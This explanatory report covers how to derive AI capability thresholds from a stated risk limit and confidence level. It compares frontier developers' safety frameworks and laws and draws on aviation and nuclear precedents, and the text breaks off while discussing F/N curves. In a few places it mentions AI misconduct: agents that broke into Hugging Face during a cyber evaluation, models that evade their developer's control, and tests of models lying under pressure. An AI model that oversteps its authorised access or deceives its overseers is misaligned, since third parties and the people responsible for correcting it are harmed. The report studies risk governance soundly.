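# Setting AI capability thresholds at a stated acceptable risk when the risk estimates are uncertain

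## What a threshold at a stated risk level has to say

An AI capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, chosen in advance, above which a developer must hold back an AI model or add stronger safeguards. Such abilities include giving a novice workable help with a biological weapon and breaking into a company's network without human guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers publish such thresholds in documents they call safety frameworks. These cover "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

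A capability threshold matters only because somebody expects the risk of some harm to be too high above it. That expectation depends on two numbers, even if nobody writes them down: how much risk is acceptable, and how sure whoever sets the threshold needs to be that the true risk is no higher. Setting a threshold at a stated risk level means writing down both numbers and deriving the capability level from them. The second number matters a lot for AI because nobody can yet estimate these risks well.

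### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anybody with the training records can check that figure, but it is only an indirect measure of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of large AI developers, points out that better algorithms can produce high-risk systems with less compute than previously thought necessary. A compute limit can therefore miss a small model that is dangerous, and it can also flag a large model that is harmless. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

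A capability threshold is closer to the harm, since somebody has to measure what the model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines it as the point where people who can use the model become much more able to do severe harm than they would be with the tools that already exist. Usage varies. Some practitioners mean a level of ability together with the safeguards that would make it tolerable, and others mean the level of ability alone. The second usage is better for deriving a number, because it keeps the thing to measure apart from the action that follows. (A "red line" is different again: it usually means an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.)

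A risk threshold, or risk limit, is the highest probability or rate of a specified harm that whoever sets it will accept over a specified period. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used such limits. An AI threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are the more principled tool, but that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably enough to base a release decision on them. They recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then decide whether to release a model mainly by the capability thresholds. Risk estimates may inform the release decision but should not determine it. The paper would give risk estimates a more direct role if they became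 more reliable. It also takes the view that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits.

This arrangement puts the uncertain risk calculations early, when there is time to argue about them. On the day of the decision, people only have to determine whether a measured ability is above the threshold. But any mistake in linking risk to capability becomes part of the threshold, where it is hard to see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and that the proxy often leaves out factors external to the model, such as the threat landscape. If the number of competent criminal groups doubles, for example, the same model carries more risk, and a threshold based on last year's count is too high even though the model's test scores are unchanged.

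Expert opinion is consistent with the recommendation but does not settle it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable, and they generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainties. They reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. The survey is weak evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea, because it included no direct question about that and fewer than half of those invited took part.

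### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

If a developer announces that it is "95% confident" that a model's risk is acceptable, the other 5% could be the chance that the developer has underestimated the risk, the chance that its test result is wrong, or the chance of a disaster, which would be alarmingly high. Reducing each of these probabilities takes different work.

The probability of harm is the chance that the bad event happens, such as 1 in 1,000 per year. Safeguards reduce it. The probability that this estimate is too low is the chance that the true figure is higher, such as 1 in 200 per year. Further safeguards may help with that too, but evidence about attackers, defences and how much the model helps is needed to narrow the uncertainty. A test may also misjudge the model, for example by giving it a low score when a determined user could get much more out of it, and this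 calls for better testing.

The difference between the first two comes from two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a woman who has caught the same bus for ten years knows that it arrives too late for her train about one morning in twenty. She still cannot tell whether it will be late tomorrow, and keeping more records will not help. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation that remains even when every probability is known. Her new neighbour faces the same chance, but he also does not know whether the bus is late one morning in twenty or one in five. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and he can reduce it by recording when the bus arrives for a month or two. If he can tolerate missing the train one morning in ten, he needs to estimate how often the bus is late and judge how sure he is that the true rate is below one in ten.

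Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American risk analysts, made this distinction central to their definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, which is in principle a hard number, and "probability" for a degree of belief, a measure of what somebody knows. Not all other writers adopted these terms. Kaplan later drew up a table of the rival meanings of "probability", titled "Linguistic Chaos", with "aleatory" in one column and "confidence" in another.

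The two men measured degrees of belief by comparing them to a blindfolded draw from a lottery basket of 1,000 well-mixed, numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident as you would be of drawing number 632 or less. Likewise, an assessor who sees a 5% chance of having underestimated a risk should find it as plausible that the true risk is above the limit as that the next coupon will be numbered 50 or lower.

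One objection to relying on a degree of belief about AI risk is that it is too uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reasons: there is little historical data, the failures may be of a new kind, and the interaction between technology and society is hard to model. Kaplan and Garrick answered this kind of objection by calling probability the science of handling the lack of data, so a shortage of data is a reason to use it. That seems right. A developer who releases a model has acted on some belief about the risk, and a number at least lets other people see what it was. But their argument gives no reason to think the number is accurate, so it makes sense to keep uncertain estimates out of the final release decision where a measurement can be used instead.

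Test error can be large even when a test has no bias at all. The clearest demonstration comes from factories, where engineers approve a production process if an index of its quality, estimated from a sample, reaches a fixed value. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) sets out the standard result that a process whose true quality sits exactly at the required value passes about half the time. The chance of passing is approximately

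$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(C_{\text{true}} - C_0)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $C_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $C_0$ the required value, $n$ the sample size, $\sigma$ the spread of the estimate before dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. By this formula, a process that falls short by one standard error ($\sigma/\sqrt{n}$) still passes about 16% of the time. For a dangerous ability the direction flips, because a low score is the passing one, but the arithmetic is the same: a model slightly above a capability threshold has a good chance of scoring below it.

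### The parts of a complete statement

Kaplan and Garrick reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They insisted on treating risk as probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two makes a rare catastrophe look identical to a frequent nuisance. Anyone setting a limit on risk therefore has to specify severity separately from probability, along with several other things. Koessler and colleagues discuss many of them, including the type of harm, the time window, the territory and causation. The full list for a capability threshold at a stated risk level has eight parts.

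1. The harm. The description should be tight enough for two people to agree afterwards whether the event happened, and whether the model counts as having caused it.
2. Its severity, in deaths, money or some other unit.
3. The period. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years, so a figure without a period has no definite meaning.
4. The population or deployment covered. A model that a few hundred vetted companies can use is a different case from one that anybody can download and modify.
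5. The risk limit, written r*.
6. The permitted exceedance probability, written α (alpha). This is the largest chance that the author will accept of the true risk being above r*.
7. The capability measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives as examples a test score, the number of software vulnerabilities that a model finds from a given list, and performance at "high-school level". Experts would have to argue about the last of these case by case. The paper's firmest advice is to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation and not to debate it once results are in.
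8. The safeguards assumed. The same ability may be tolerable behind identity checks and a filter on requests, and intolerable without them.

Whoever sets the threshold must also specify whether the risk limit applies to all the risk that remains after safeguards (residual risk) or only to the risk the model adds to some baseline (marginal risk). Developers tend to prefer marginal risk, and Ziosi and colleagues found them using different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's. A moving baseline is dangerous because small increases can add up. If each new model may add 1 in 1,000 per year to the risk of its predecessor, ten releases can add 1 in 100 per year without any of them exceeding the limit. Setting the baseline at a fixed date prevents this.

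It also helps to record who made the estimate and when, because an exceedance probability depends on who is assessing the risk and what evidence they have. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox without knowing it. If asked whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not, which was reasonable given what he knew. Similarly, two competent teams can reach different figures for the same model, and one team's figure can change quickly when new evidence comes in.

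### The formal rule

With these parts in place, the threshold follows from a short rule:

$$c^* = \max\{\,c : P(R(c') > r^*) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } c' \le c\,\}$$

Here c is a capability level, and R(c') is the true risk from a model at level c' under the deployment and safeguards in the statement. R is itself a probability or a rate, such as a yearly chance of harm, and nobody knows its exact value. The outer P expresses this uncertainty. The threshold is the highest capability level such that, at that level and every level below it, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is no more than α.

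As a hypothetical example, let capability be the number of tasks out of 100 that a model solves, and let α be 5%. Suppose assessors put the exceedance probability at 1% for a model that solves 20 tasks, 2% at 30, 5% at 40 and 11% at 50, with a steady rise in between. Then c* is 40.

The phrase "for every c' up to c" matters only if risk can fall as capability rises. Suppose that at 70 tasks the exceedance probability falls back to 4%, because at that level defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them. A rule based only on the highest acceptable level would put the threshold at 70 or above, and so would allow a model at 50. The full rule keeps the threshold at 40. A developer with good evidence about the higher safe region could still argue for a separate permission there.

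The choice of α strongly affects where the threshold falls. Someone who sets the threshold where their best estimate of the risk meets the limit has in effect chosen an α of about 50%, if "best estimate" means that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below it. Any smaller α gives a lower threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin, and its size depends on how uncertain the estimates are. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to the AI Act, calls for a safety margin of this general kind. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often fail to include one.

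The rule limits how often the author may be wrong, but not how badly. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 per year, and assessors are 95% sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000 but see a 5% chance that it is 1 in 10. With α at 5%, the model passes. Yet the probability-weighted average risk is about 1 in 200, five times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. Someone making a one-time decision about this model should probably care more about that average than about the exceedance probability. To address this, an author can also require the average risk to stay under r*, or can choose a much smaller α.

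The rule also depends on c, the model's actual capability, but in practice the developer sees only a test score. Tests can misjudge a model, so a score just under c* is weak evidence that the model's capability is under c*.

### A vague sentence and a complete one

Here is a threshold in a style that is easy to write and hard to apply:

> Stronger safeguards apply once a model meaningfully increases the risk of a serious cyberattack.

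The wording is invented but close to real practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published documents, quotes one framework's definition of critical thresholds as capabilities that "present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". That framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no probability for it. It scored 10% on whether its risk tolerance combines scenarios with numerical probabilities.

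A complete version takes more words. Every figure in it is invented too:

> The developer may offer a model to the public through its own online service, with identity checks and a filter on cyber requests, if the model can solve no more than 40 of the 100 tasks in a named test set. For models within that limit, the developer's assessors estimate no more than a 5% chance that such a release raises the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing at least $1 billion worldwide by more than 1 in 1,000, compared with the tools available to attackers on 1 January 2026. If a model can solve more than 40 tasks, the developer withholds it until stronger safeguards are in place.

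The complete sentence has all eight parts and a fixed baseline. Two honest people using the vague sentence can disagree about whether a test result shows a "meaningful" increase, and neither can show the other to be wrong. They can still disagree when using the complete sentence, but they have to say which part they dispute. An insurer might think $1 billion is too high. A security researcher might accept the limit but dispute the assessors' 5%, because a group she follows has just become much more capable.

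Figures like these can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores may compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A reader who sees "40 of the 100 tasks" may forget how much guesswork went into the 40. Developers can partly guard against this by publishing α and the reasoning behind it next to the threshold, so that the uncertainty stays visible.

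## How developers and laws word their thresholds in 2026

The large developers' safety frameworks each include some of the eight parts listed above, and they mostly omit the same ones. They describe the harm at length, and most give some idea of its severity. Two compare the developer's models with the tools available in a fixed past year. None states a probability of harm, a period over which to count that harm, or a permitted chance of being wrong. The laws have a similar gap. California's law defines the severity of a catastrophe in numbers but describes its likelihood only in words.

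### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The threshold for novel weapons is the most tightly specified. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. According to the footnotes, the weapons must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, the team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists in the world. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

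That covers the harm, its severity, the attacker and the baseline. For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The recommendation uses "significantly" in place of the risk limit r* and "strong" in place of α.

Two readers can interpret these words correctly and still set limits on added risk that differ by a factor of 100. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 per year without the model. A reader who considers a doubling significant would limit the added risk to 1 in 10,000 per year. Another who ignores any increase under one percentage point would set the limit at 1 in 100.

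Anthropic also addresses the recommendation to the industry as a whole and does not promise to follow it alone. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", though it put no figure on "acceptable". The company now argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace. It has replaced the old commitment with regular Risk Reports on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that these reports "quantify risk", but the current policy asks for an overall risk assessment without specifying a unit, so a report could meet the requirement without giving a number.

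Anthropic uses numbers in its threshold for automated research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. These figures measure capability, not harm. Even so, Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

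The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required tests to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) short of a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. It also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal at the time but said that quantitative predictions may become necessary later.

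### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose definition of "severe harm" appeared in the previous section, has two levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide.

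OpenAI's framework gives a number for severity and a date for the baseline, which is more than most frameworks do. "Meaningful" serves the same purpose as Anthropic's "significantly". An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI generally does not specify what level of assurance its safeguards must reach, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. In this report's terms, α is missing for both the safeguards and the threshold.

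OpenAI may soon replace this text. In July 2026, a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cited that incident and preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early October.

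OpenAI still uses the old threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that the model meets it. In the company's plain-language version, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on "many well-protected systems" without human direction. People can argue over "many" and "well-protected", but a tester would know what to try, which they wouldn't with "meaningful help". The wording has no link to harm, so a reader cannot work out from it how much more likely a $1 billion attack becomes once a model has this ability.

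### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a technical term for the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The threshold therefore implies a calculation, but DeepMind gives neither number. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying the two also applies here.

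Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, then identifies scenarios that could produce them. A model poses critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, and high risk if it gives significant help without enabling the scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold hard to meet. If a group could carry out an attack without AI but would probably fail, a model that made the group ten times as likely to succeed would not uniquely enable the attack. That model might still add more risk than one that made a very unlikely attack possible for the first time.

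Ziosi and colleagues criticize frameworks of this kind more generally, naming Meta's and OpenAI's. They argue that linking a capability to a broad harm scenario mainly shows that harm is possible, and that a safeguard is hard to justify or calibrate when it is not tied to a concrete accident.

xAI comes closest to a numerical probability. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model may be deployed if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things like weapons. A second criterion is that the model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anybody with the test questions can check these figures, which is a real advantage. But they are probabilities of a model's behaviour in a test, and a long way from a probability of harm.

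A persistent user shows how far. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Real attempts are not independent, since a model may always refuse one question and always answer another. To convert the 1 in 20 into a yearly risk, someone would still have to estimate how many people try, how often they retry, and how much the answers help them.

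### State laws and the EU Code

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from public sources, which creates a kind of baseline that moves as more information becomes public.

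SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it sets no capability threshold itself. It thus leaves developers to specify likelihood, which they do with words such as "significantly". A developer's definition of catastrophic risk also need not match the law's. Anthropic's scaling policy uses the term in its plain meaning, and the company deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

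The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. That would have set a legal limit on risk, but with the word "unreasonable" instead of a number. After the governor signed the act, amendments replaced most of the text with less strict wording modelled on California's law.

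The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies methods in more detail than either state law. The final version, published in July 2025, commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Every signatory must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For these, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also use risk estimates in defining the tiers. They must then apply their criteria with a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, tests that don't draw out a model's full capabilities, and attackers getting around safeguards.

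This is nearly a full method for setting a threshold at a stated risk level, but the Code does not require a numerical probability or set the size of the margin. A signatory can express its estimate as a percentage range next to a range of damage in euros, as a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a single word such as "moderate".

The table compares the wording of one representative threshold from each company. It has no column for a time period because none of these thresholds specifies one.

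| Source and date | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Baseline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | COVID-19 or worse | "Significantly more likely" | Best AI models of 2023 | "Strong argument" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Known biological or chemical threats | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Meaningful" help | Tools of 2021 | None |
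| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | "Severe scale" | "Additional expected harm" | No date | Early-warning tests, no figure |
| Meta, February 2025 | Named cyber, chemical and biological scenarios | "Catastrophic" | "Uniquely enable" | No date | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | None | None |
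| California, SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, loss of control | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Public information | None |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Four compulsory risks | Developer estimates it | Developer estimates it, in words or numbers | Not fixed | Safety margin, no figure |

### Why developers leave the numbers out

The most common explanation is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed this with developers and with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the organisers' account, participants gave some of the same reasons as the Frontier Model Forum (the technology is new and there are few past incidents to count), and added that the risks of general-purpose systems are especially hard to estimate.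 A respondent to the OECD's public consultation, which Schuett and colleagues analysed alongside their survey, said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

Some people at the Paris meeting objected that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss numerical thresholds. This is a fair answer to anybody who wants to wait until the field is mature, but it is weaker evidence that the numbers would be any good. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, whereas attackers change their behaviour after reading the safety report.

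The same participants also warned that a number can look more objective than it is and conceal how far a threshold rests on value judgements. That is true, but it doesn't favour "significantly", which rests on the same judgements and conceals more of them. If a company writes "1 in 1,000 per year", a critic can call it too high.

Legal exposure gives developers another reason to avoid numerical thresholds. They seldom cite it, so this is an inference from their incentives. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. If a company promises to keep a risk below 1 in 1,000 and later estimates it at 2 in 1,000, it has documented its own breach. Promising "a strong argument" instead leaves it room to dispute whether the argument was strong. A memo stating an accepted number of deaths would also be much more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer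 in front of a jury than one that described the risk only in words.

One result from the survey by Schuett and colleagues fits this explanation. Experts rated the statement that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents outside the private sector averaged 0.70, and those in the private sector averaged −0.08. This is suggestive at most, because only about a fifth of the respondents who named a sector worked in the private one. The paper also reports the largest gaps among 98 statements, and some of those gaps will be due to chance. People in companies may also be more sceptical because they have tried to make risk estimates.

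Experts as a whole were lukewarm about quantitative thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative averaged 0.62, compared with 1.42 for the statement that they should be justified. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed with the first statement, the highest share for any statement in the survey. Experts supported using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a strict rule against deploying a model over the limit (0.00), mainly because they did not trust the estimates. Much of the resistance therefore seems to be to numbers that bind automatically, and someone can oppose those while still wanting companies to publish their estimates.

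### A threshold in words still accepts a risk

The main argument for stating risk limits as numbers is that a developer chooses limits even if it doesn't state them. If it releases every model up to a capability level described only in words, it has accepted the risk that models at that level carry. Anyone who estimates that risk can work out which limits the developer has in effect chosen.

For instance, assessors might see a 30% chance that the yearly risk at the threshold is above 1 in 10,000, and a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. The developer has then accepted a limit of 1 in 10,000 with α at 30%. It has equally accepted a limit of 1 in 1,000 with α at 5%. In general, a capability level c₀ together with a set of beliefs about its risk gives a whole curve of such pairs:

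$$\alpha(r) = P(R(c_0) > r)$$

Even if a developer does not know where this curve lies, it cannot honestly say that there is no accepted risk. But publishing a badly wrong number could do harm if it reassured people who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an expert meeting at Oxford, recommends different methods for different harms. Where a reasonable risk model can be built, it says developers should define tiers by the probability and severity of harm. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, as they may be for loss of control, developers should describe a set of representative scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower ones. The paper recommends tiers based on capability alone, which most companies now use, only as a last resort when even scenarios do not work.

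The memo also recommends safety buffers that grow with measurement error and with the severity of the tier. A developer with poor tests would have to stay further below the threshold, but could move somewhat closer by improving them. Anthropic abandoned a similar buffer in 2024, though that buffer's size did not depend on how good the measurement was.

Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to begin with numbers. Companies and governments already record incidents, so there is a baseline. They also expect AI to cause small harms before large ones, because attackers will use it on weak systems before it can break strong ones, and each small attack will produce data. That expectation looks less safe after 2026. A model that can already break into many well-protected systems may not leave a long run of small incidents to learn from. Incident records still provide a baseline,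 though, which makes it awkward that OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity contains no probability. OpenAI used that threshold for one of its most consequential safety decisions, in the domain where outside experts thought numbers were most feasible.

A developer that distrusts single figures could publish a range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year. The EU Code already accepts this form. Even a range that wide would rule out an interpretation that ignores anything under one percentage point, and it would let outsiders object to the level of risk as well as to the wording. The surveyed experts wanted outsiders to have a say. They gave the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds an average score of −1.43, the lowest of the 98 statements.

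## Choosing the acceptable level of risk

Deriving a capability threshold requires a risk limit, which evidence about AI cannot supply because how much risk people should accept is a value judgement. Regulators in other industries have been making that judgement for decades, and Koessler and colleagues found three main ways they arrive at a number. Regulators look at the risks people already accept in ordinary life, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The well-known figures were therefore derived less carefully than their precision suggests, so it helps to know where a figure came from before using it for AI.

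### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guideline is that each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a fault that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of about 1 in a billion per flight-hour or less. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde.

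In the 1960s those regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about 1 in a million per flight-hour, and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10% of such accidents. Systems as a whole should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against a combined limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

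$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Aviation regulators set their acceptable level of risk by dividing the accident rate at the time by a convenient round number. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed under it and the FAA's other design rules have proved acceptably safe in service. AI developers have no comparable record to check a guess against.

The figure also means little without its unit. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would suffer a catastrophic failure about once every three years if every aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of exactly 1 in a billion per flight hour. AI has no obvious counterpart to the flight hour. A limit of 1 in a billion per query would allow an average of one catastrophe a day from a service that handles a billion queries a day, while a limit of 1 in a billion per model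 per year would be far stricter than anything the FAA expects of an airliner.

For milder failures the FAA allows higher probabilities, in steps of 100:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
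| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, and it generally considers numerical analysis too uncertain to show by itself that a combination of failures is improbable enough. For some escape equipment, it has abandoned probabilities because evacuations vary too much, and it instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. AI regulators could adopt these practices more easily than the FAA's numerical threshold.

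### Two limits instead of one

Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

The reasoning appears in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for the general public when it licensed the country's nuclear sites. The document distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it pretty much as it is.

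HSE compared nuclear risks with familiar ones to give readers a sense of scale. Each year in Britain, traffic killed more than 5,000 people, roughly 1 in 10,000 of the population, and gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 in a million. Someone who went solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend ran a risk of about 1 in 100 per year. But HSE warned that the same probability does not mean the same thing to everyone, and that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the ones they choose. This matters for anyone who would justify an AI limit by comparing it with driving, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk.

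Between the two limits, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator can refuse a further safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now regulates British nuclear sites. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) states that neither the courts nor the regulator has a formula for "grossly". For high risks, ONR inspectors start from a factor of 10.

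Suppose that better identity checks would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 5 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. On average, they would prevent $200,000 of damage a year. Under a rule that requires any safeguard costing less than 10 times the average damage it prevents, the developer would have to install the checks if they cost less than $2 million a year.

A developer under this rule would have two capability thresholds, one for each risk limit. It could not deploy a model above the upper threshold without safeguards that reduced the risk. Between the two thresholds, it would have to keep adding safeguards until the burden of the next one grossly outweighed its benefit. With a single limit, a developer that just met it would have no reason to reduce the risk further. But Koessler and colleagues cite critics who complain that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and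 stifles innovation.

The duty is lighter below the lower limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, lets an operator there rely on codes, standards and established good practice, if they are up to date and relevant. AI developers have much less established practice to rely on, so even a low-risk model would probably need its own safety argument.

The US nuclear safety goals, which date from the 1980s, set limits relative to existing risks. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and a similar goal applies to cancer. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way of making electricity, and that it uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants need new general requirements. That use is similar to setting capability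 thresholds from a risk limit. Under a relative goal, however, a plant could become twice as dangerous and still meet the goal if other accidents became twice as common.

All these nuclear limits concern accidents. ONR does not estimate the risk of sabotage and theft numerically, because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately. Its inspectors instead consider the state's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and what an attack could do. Most AI capability thresholds concern deliberate misuse, which weakens nuclear safety as a precedent for numerical AI limits. It is still possible to set a numerical limit on the risk of misuse, but the nuclear industry has not shown that such a limit works.

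### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people could die at once. If a million people each face a 1 in a million chance of death per year, the risk could come from a hazard that kills about one of them each year or from a disaster that has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing them all. Many regulators set a separate limit for large accidents. ONR, for instance, has a target for accidents that could kill 100 people or more.

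The usual tool is a frequency-severity curve, or F/N curve. It shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of events that kill at least N people. A typical limit has the form

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

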